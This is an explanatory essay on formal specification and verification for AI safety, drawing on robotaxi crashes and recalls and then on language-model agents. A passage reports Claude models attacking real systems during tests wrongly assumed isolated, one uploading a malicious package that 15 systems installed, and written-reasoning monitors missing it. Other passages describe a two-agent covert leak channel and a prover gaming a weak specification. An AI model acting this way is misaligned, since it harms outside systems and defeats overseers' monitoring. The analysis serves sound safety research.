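The Uber car also had a specification error. If avoiding a collision required emergency braking, the software delayed braking for one second in case the alarm was false or the human operator took over. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car only slowed gradually, as it did in Tempe. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had correctly placed an obstacle in the car's path, so better information would not have changed its response.

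The software lacked a rule to make an unavoidable collision as gentle as possible. If the car had immediately braked at its limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would still have hit the woman, but at about 28 kilometres an hour instead of 63. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, and with that limit the car would have hit her at about 56. Uber has since removed the one-second delay, allowed the car to brake even when it can't avoid a crash, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking can increase.

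A specification that only distinguishes "collision" from "no collision" has the same gap. With a severity score, a single simulated crash would have exposed the problem.

The software and the operator both contributed to the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

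### The person under the car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again and dragged her about 6 metres, but she survived.

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the car was meant to pull over out of traffic, and in others to stay where it was. In this crash, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software wrongly recorded a side collision and commanded the car to pull over. Carrier Management (2024) reported that an error about the car's own location also contributed.

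Pulling over is sensible after two cars scrape each other, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Given a correct description of the collision, the car should have stayed put, so the error was in the model, which lacked a state variable for whether someone might be under the car.

The software had enough information to treat this as possible. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the crash from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and its camera captured the first collision. The car stopped tracking her reliably two seconds before hitting her, and last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. After the impact, it stood still for only about a twentieth of a second. One camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly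 and never classified them.

A more cautious rule would not depend on the type of collision:

**G ((collided ∧ v = 0) → (v = 0 W confirmed_clear))**

One rule would keep a car stopped after a collision until a sensor or a remote operator has confirmed that nobody is under it or touching it. The rule would have let the Cruise car move if "confirmed" meant only that the software detected no one.

A verifier could have found the failure beforehand only if the world model continued past the first collision. Engineers who want to prevent collisions can reasonably end every simulated run at the first one. Then no trajectory has a person under the car, so the policy passes, and the formula can detect the violation only after a real crash. Test driving would not have been a practical alternative. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million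 to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering one.

The software also failed to account for a possible collision between the other car and the pedestrian, even though, 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its predicted paths for the two were consistent with one. A formal model could easily have the same gap. If pedestrians in the model can only walk or run, none of its trajectories will include one car throwing a person in front of another.

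The robotaxi had also accelerated from about 9 to 22 kilometres an hour while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. Koopman thinks this may have violated Californian law, which requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary. A formal version of this rule would have had to define "as necessary". It could have exposed the behaviour before the crash, because a car that accelerates towards people who are leaving its lane will also do so on ordinary journeys.

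Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and updated the part that both classifies a collision and selects the response. The company said an updated car would have remained stationary in this crash. It did not say whether the update improved the classification or made the rule for responding more cautious. If only the classification improved, the car could still drag someone the next time it misclassifies a collision.

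### The school bus that was also a priority vehicle

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while it displays its stop signals. Waymo's robotaxis were designed to do this, but also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how these two aims came into conflict after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

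The prediction was often wrong, but the rules were also at fault because they did not give staying stopped priority over getting out of a bus's way. Even a car that really is in the way should not drive past the bus while children are boarding. The older prediction method had hidden this gap because it did not produce the conflict between staying stopped and moving.

A formal specification would probably have exposed the gap beforehand. The two rules require opposite actions whenever a bus is displaying its signals and the car appears to be blocking it. A program can find this combination without data from the road. But a modeller might exclude it as impossible, since a bus loading children is not trying to leave. The check therefore has to cover every situation the software might wrongly infer, as well as every situation that can occur.

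Waymo identified the problem in October 2025, the same month that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation. Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The update stops cars from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped, so it should work even if a prediction is wrong. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

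According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, five of them after a 5 November letter in which Waymo offered reassurance about its software updates. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

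An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car's rule could have been right, but the car received a false answer about the state of the bus. A verifier would approve this behaviour if its world model treated remote assistants as always right, but would reject it if the model included wrong answers, unless the car had to get further evidence before moving.

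On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents took place after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This suggests an improvement, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

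### Floods, roadworks and a hidden child

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water that might have been too deep to cross, on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. It slowed down but drove in. The car had detected the hazard but lacked a rule to stop before water that might be impassable. A verifier could have found this gap if its world model allowed the water to be any depth, because some depths are dangerous at any speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy of weather-related restrictions and map changes that keep cars away from roads likely to flood. This narrows the operational design domain but does not correct the car's response if it still meets a flood.

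Another recall in 2026 involved both types of error. Waymo cars had driven into closed motorway construction zones, including seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, but does not specify which error each car made. The remedy addresses both errors and also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which gives some protection when recognition is uncertain.

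A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 closely resembles the scene with the parked van. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. To classify the error, if there was one, investigators would need to know whether the software accounted for a possible hidden child and, if so, what speed its rules permitted.

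### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law applies whenever developers optimise a measure that usually rises and falls with what they care about. Optimisation selects whatever scores best, including behaviour that improves the score without improving anything else. A car can therefore routinely exploit a loophole that few human drivers would ever use.

Suppose developers try to minimise hard braking, because drivers who look well ahead rarely need it. Over a million kilometres, the software detects 1,000 emergencies, of which 990 are false alarms and 10 are real. The developers add a one-second delay before the car brakes. During the delay, 950 of the false alarms disappear, so the number of hard stops falls from 1,000 to 50. But in all 10 real emergencies the car now brakes a second late, which at 20 metres per second means 20 metres further down the road. The number of hard stops does not reflect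 this, because a late stop counts the same as a prompt one.

Uber's one-second delay worked similarly. Uber added it because it was concerned about false alarms. That is different from optimising a count of them, and the NTSB does not describe the delay as a case of Goodhart's law. After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms, but this was at test speeds of no more than 40 kilometres an hour.

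Optimisation can also exploit errors in a world model. A planner that looks for the fastest safe route will favour places where the model wrongly predicts that nobody can step into the road.

One partial defence is to write several specifications and require the car to satisfy all of them. In the example, a limit on the time between detecting a real hazard and braking would rule out the delay. The defence works only if the specifications have different gaps. A passenger comfort score would not help, because it might also improve when the car brakes less.

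Developers can also use conservative rules, which forbid some acceptable behaviour in order to exclude everything unacceptable. For example, a rule could require a car to stay still after a collision until the area is confirmed clear. But a rule that is cautious about one harm can increase another. Before the San Francisco crash, Cruise had been strongly criticised because stranded robotaxis were blocking traffic. Koopman suggests this criticism may have contributed to a design in which the car moved out of the way without waiting for a person's approval.

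Another defence is to search for cases where candidate rules disagree, as NeuroSTAR does with its translations of traffic law. Suppose a team is choosing between "after a collision, leave the traffic lane" and "after a collision, stay still until everyone nearby is accounted for". Both may seem right in every example the team has discussed. A program can search the world model for a situation where one rule requires the car to move and the other requires it to stay, such as a collision just after a pedestrian has disappeared from view. Most people would know immediately which action is right. But the search covers only situations in the model. If nobody can be under the car in the model, the search will find only that the second rule blocks traffic for longer, and the team may choose the first.

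## What carries over from cars to general-purpose AI agents

Driving is well suited to formal methods because engineers know the physics of braking, cars mostly keep to roads, traffic law already covers much of what drivers may do, and people largely agree on what counts as a crash. A general-purpose AI agent, usually a language model with access to software tools, might write a company's programs, answer its email or run its laboratory experiments. Each of these jobs has only some of these advantages.

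| | Driving | Writing software | Sending messages | Running experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of change | Known, apart from grip and wear | Exact rules for how programs run | None for how readers react | Good for equipment, poor for living cells |
| Setting | Roads | One computer, if it is isolated | Anyone with an address | One laboratory, until something leaves it |
| Existing rules | Detailed traffic codes | Access policies and contracts | General laws on fraud, privacy and libel | Safety procedures and permits |
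| Harm | Mostly clear | Clear for lost data, less so for subtle bugs | Depends on the reader | Clear for a fire, less so for a dangerous discovery |

In some ways, software is easier to verify than driving. A processor follows its instructions far more exactly than a tyre follows a friction formula, and an agent can usually wait for a verifier to finish, while a car moving at 20 metres per second cannot. But an agent has many more possible actions. A car's software chooses little more than an acceleration and a steering angle, whereas there are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible commands of 100 typed characters, and a single command can start a program that keeps acting by itself. Physics also still matters, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

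### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications, like world models, by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column adds examples.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A model trained only to predict text |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Raters choose the better of two chatbot answers |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | A behaviour document that a model uses to grade answers |
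| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The RSS following distance, or file permissions |
| 4 | Logical rules in which neural networks define some concepts | "Stop for pedestrians", where a network decides who is one |
| 5 | Rules built from parts that AI writes and people audit | Machine-translated traffic laws, if experts checked every formula |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A complete mathematical definition of harm, which so far exists only in outline |
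| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | None |

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models should behave. These belong at Level 2 when a model interprets them. Their great advantage is broad coverage, because companies can ask for honesty or tact without defining either. But the text has no fixed mathematical meaning. Two models may apply the same sentence differently, and so may one model if someone rephrases the question. These documents can guide training and testing, but they can't yet support a proof, because a verifier would have to work out how a neural network interprets the text in every possible conversation.

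Level 4 has a smaller version of this problem, since a proof about "pedestrians" covers only those the network recognises. Level 3 avoids it by leaving most of what people care about unspecified, which can be a reasonable trade-off for an agent with a narrow job.

### Keeping customer data inside a company

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why some invoices are wrong, with the rule that customer data must never leave the company. The agent can read files, write files and send messages. Engineers put a label on every file that may contain customer data, and the world model tracks the labels:

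- **Reading:** If the agent reads a labelled file, the agent gets a label too and keeps it.
- **Writing:** If the agent has a label, any file it writes to gets one.
- **Sending:** Every message to the outside passes through a gateway, which blocks it if the agent has a label.

The model allows any sequence of these actions instead of predicting what the agent will do, much as the two-car model allows any braking up to a limit. The guarantee therefore also covers an agent that misunderstands its task or obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a file.

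The specification compares two runs that start with different customer data but are otherwise identical, including any random numbers the agent uses. The messages that leave the company must be the same in both. Until the agent reads a labelled file, it has seen the same things in both runs, so it sends the same messages. After that, the gateway lets nothing out. Outsiders therefore cannot learn anything about the customer data from the messages.

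This proof fails if there are two agents. Suppose the first reads the customer database and then writes to a shared file only if a certain customer is behind with payments. The second, which has read no customer data, opens the shared file and then sends a fixed message to an outside address. If the first agent wrote to the file, the second picks up a label by opening it, and the gateway blocks the message. Otherwise the message arrives, and the recipient knows that the customer is not behind with payments. Engineers can close this gap by fixing all file labels in advance and letting a labelled agent write only to labelled files.

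Such strict separation makes it hard for agents to work together. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes verified mechanisms that let agents share resources but limit how fast information can pass between them. It also proposes network equipment that guarantees an agent can't upload more than a set amount of data. Such a cap protects large files better than small ones. At 1 megabyte a day, an agent would need about 1,370 years to upload a 500-gigabyte file, such as the weights of a large model, but it could upload 5,000 customer records of 200 bytes each on the first day.

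The guarantee assumes that the labels are complete, that the gateway is the only way out, and that nobody inside passes the data on. An employee who pastes a customer's address into an unlabelled bug report breaks the first assumption. The rule is also inconvenient, because an agent that has read the database can't email a customer a corrected invoice. If an employee can approve exceptions, that person has to judge what counts as customer data, which is the judgement the labels were supposed to replace. The rule also doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as an agent deleting every invoice.

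Even so, restrictions like these are useful, and they fit current advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing agents. The first of the companion report's ten principles is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs.

### When the network was not closed

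*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were wrongly assumed to be cut off from the internet. In these tests of hacking ability, the models had to find a secret on a target machine in a fictional scenario. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

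The rule "attack whatever you can reach" is harmless if nothing outside the test is reachable, so the false description of the network was an error in the world model. But the rules were also at fault, because none of the prompts listed the permitted targets. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Even when researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

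Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A short program could have partly checked the isolation before each run by trying to contact a known outside address and cancelling the test if it got a reply. A failed attempt would not have proved isolation, since another route might have been open.

### "Give no harmful advice"

Dalrymple and colleagues use the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice as an example of a specification that is hard to write. Suppose someone asks whether they can drive after taking a hay-fever tablet, and the chatbot replies that most people can. To predict the effect of that reply, a world model would need to include which tablet it was, how this person reacts to it, what else they have taken and how they interpret "most people". To determine whether the reply caused harm, the model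 would also need to include what the person would have done without the reply.

If a modeller handles these unknowns through nondeterminism, the possible trajectories include cases in which a reader drives while drowsy after a "yes", misreads a warning, or gets no answer and drives anyway. If the specification forbids every trajectory that ends in a crash, no reply satisfies it, and neither does silence. In the crossing scene, a person's top running speed limits where they can be a second later, but no comparable limit applies to what someone may do after reading a sentence. Probabilities would help only if someone could estimate them for each question, wording and kind of reader.

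A specification could avoid modelling the reader by requiring that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. This needs a reliable method of extracting beliefs from a neural network, and the Mythos 5 incident suggests that such a method is far away. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity gave only weak evidence that such statements might not match its internal state. "Harm" is also vague, so people would disagree about some replies even if they knew all the facts.

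Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a medical agent has the same difficulty. Its specification includes precise diagnosis and effective treatment recommendations, and its world model covers the human body and outside causes of disease. This describes what the specification and world model would have to contain, but does not come close to expressing either as a formula.

A narrower rule, such as "never contradict the driving warning in a medicine's leaflet", would be at Level 4, because deciding whether a freely written reply contradicts the leaflet requires another language model. An ordinary program could check the rule if the chatbot chose only from replies that pharmacists had approved, but the chatbot could then answer far fewer questions.

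*Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, is more optimistic. It announces methods that certify properties of chatbots, including the risk of catastrophic conversations, and that generalise better than benchmarks or attacks by human testers. "Catastrophic" is a better target than "harmful" because people disagree less about what counts as catastrophic. But someone still has to define the term and describe the range of conversations the certificate covers.

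### Rules for agents at work

Most formal checks on language-model agents concern the agents' actions rather than the eventual effects on people. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) lists several recent designs. One translates the agent's intended actions into logical constraints and checks them before anything runs. Another monitors conversations for violations of temporal-logic rules. A third, AgentFlow, checks policies about where an agent's data may go, using a solver that determines whether logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. Its search is bounded, and in general a search limited to a certain number of steps can't find a leak that takes more.

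Rules for agents have the same kinds of loopholes as traffic rules. For example, an engineer might require a backup before any deletion:

**G (delete(f) → O backup(f))**

O means "at some earlier moment", so a backup from last year is enough to satisfy the specification, even if the file has changed every day since. The agent can also overwrite the file with an empty one, which destroys the contents without deleting the file.

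*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that writing the specification is the main bottleneck. Programs that translate ordinary language into formal rules usually produce valid formulas, but these often have the wrong meaning, so checking an agent against them can create false confidence. Translations of Virginia's driving code have the same weakness.

Runtime monitoring is the most mature approach in the survey and the only one with demonstrated use in production. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps at a time, so it can leave a task in a bad state. Suppose an agent has to move a customer to a later flight. It cancels the old booking, which the rules allow, but the monitor blocks the new one because the fare is over the limit. The monitor has worked correctly, but the customer has no flight. To prevent this, the monitor would have to check the whole plan before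 allowing the cancellation, and fares may change in the meantime. The survey reports a study in which blocking most of transaction agents' unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. Two newer benchmarks had similar results.

Monitors that rely on a language model's judgement can also be misled by the text they read. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The company's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. The gateway in the customer-data example can't be misled in this way, because it checks only a label.

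### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thinks it would be very difficult to collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case about biology, where much of what RNA does in the human body is still unknown and a formal model would also have to include quantum chemistry.

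How much this matters depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens one of the easier targets. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list, the machine can check every order against the list without a model of a human cell, but a dangerous sequence missing from the list will get through. If the specification instead requires that no product ever harm anyone, the critics are right that current biology can't support a proof.

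In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a proponent who works with the physicist Max Tegmark replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. The customer-data example follows this advice by relying on a simple gateway, without any proof about the language model. But nobody designed people or cells to be verifiable, so where an agent affects them, engineers can only restrict what the agent can do. Another commenter, who strongly supports software that carries its own proofs, still found the more ambitious proposals "wildly unrealistic".

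Dalrymple and colleagues offer a different reply. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably, as the most worrying scenarios assume, then sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. This is only partly convincing, because a dangerous system needs just one plan that works, and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to cover every plan. The system's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network in a form that no auditor can read.

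They also point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. This keeps the guarantee from overstating what is known, but doesn't necessarily make it useful. For the hay-fever question, a range of risks that reflects this uncertainty might be too wide to distinguish a good reply from a bad one.

Their most general defence is that every safety method relies on assumptions and a model makes them explicit. This defence is strongest when the assumptions are specific. An administrator can test whether the gateway is the only way out, but writing down "the model covers every way people respond to advice" achieves little because nobody can test it. A proof may also give people too much confidence in the rest of the system. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post by a supporter of such methods, warns that a system can still have many security holes even when one component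 has been verified.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental barriers, and reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem efficiently, but engineers routinely solve many practical cases, so the result doesn't rule out verifying systems designed to be verified. The US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a proof, based on Kurt Gödel's logic, that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The customer-data guarantee would need such monitoring anyway, because someone can open a new network connection after the guarantee has been proved.

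The dispute is therefore more about how much partial guarantees can replace than about whether they are useful. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but says it is no substitute for AI safety work and that offering it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes specification and verification among its research areas, alongside risk assessment and control after deployment. It also adds preparing society for failures and misuse to the 2025 edition's three broad areas, because growing numbers of incidents have shown that prevention alone is not enough.

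### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024, its goals were to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical settings, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's outputs.

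Both plans have changed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it was turning towards cybersecurity partly because AI was changing society sooner than expected and results come faster in information technology. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control also increasingly depend on the internet, and AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA cancelled a strand on training AI models and moved its £18 million to software tools.

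The programme now has two parts. The first is developing open-source tools that let many AI agents write formal models and specifications and prove that systems meet them. The tools' languages are meant to handle continuous motion, probability and Knightian uncertainty together, which existing tools mostly treat separately. The second part applies such methods to real systems, starting with cybersecurity, and may later extend to energy grids, medical devices and supply chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

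Safeguarded AI's main products so far are theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists work on the mathematics of uncertainty, specification languages and proof certificates. Some projects have closed, and others, including one on certifying AI agents, are still active. Ammann's example of verified software that survived serious attack comes from an earlier American programme, HACMS, whose systems included a manned helicopter. Safeguarded AI has not yet produced a comparable demonstration.

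*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to build machine-checked software for running language models. Many customers' queries share the same processors, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another. Keystone's specification is unusually clear because a language model calculates the next token (a word or part of one) as an exact mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. But a proof that the software calculates this function correctly would not show that the model gives good advice.

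### When proofs become cheap

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software because specialists had to find every proof by hand. AI is changing this quickly. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that its author, a formal-methods specialist working alone, verified a complete system in five weeks, from an application down to the chip design, using consumer AI subscriptions. The author doesn't claim that others would get the same result. The paper's main finding is that verification at this speed saves work, because it lets people use large amounts of AI-written code that they could never review themselves.

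Because a small program can check the proofs, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", according to ARIA's 2026 funding call. Ammann expects that people will instead have to trust mainly the specifications and assumptions, which they will need to examine carefully.

Tasks that already have a good specification should benefit first. For example, when AI translates an old program into a safer programming language, the old program can serve as the specification for a proof that the new one behaves the same way. But the translation preserves any mistakes in the old program's behaviour unless engineers specify what should change.

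Where no specification exists, someone has to write one, and a capable prover can make a bad one more dangerous. Suppose engineers ask an AI system for a program that sorts a list of customers, along with a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system under pressure to produce proofs that pass may well find that program before one that sorts. To rule it out, the engineers also have to require that the output contain exactly the same customers as the input.

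Mistakes in the world model can be harder to notice. If two assumptions contradict each other, every statement follows from them. Suppose a model of the invoice system states that the agent always has a label and also that it starts without one. A prover can then derive both "no customer data ever leaves" and "all customer data leaves", and the checker will accept both proofs. Engineers can catch this mistake by also asking for one complete run that satisfies every assumption, such as a day on which the agent reads the database and finds the faulty invoice, because the proof is worthless if no such run exists.
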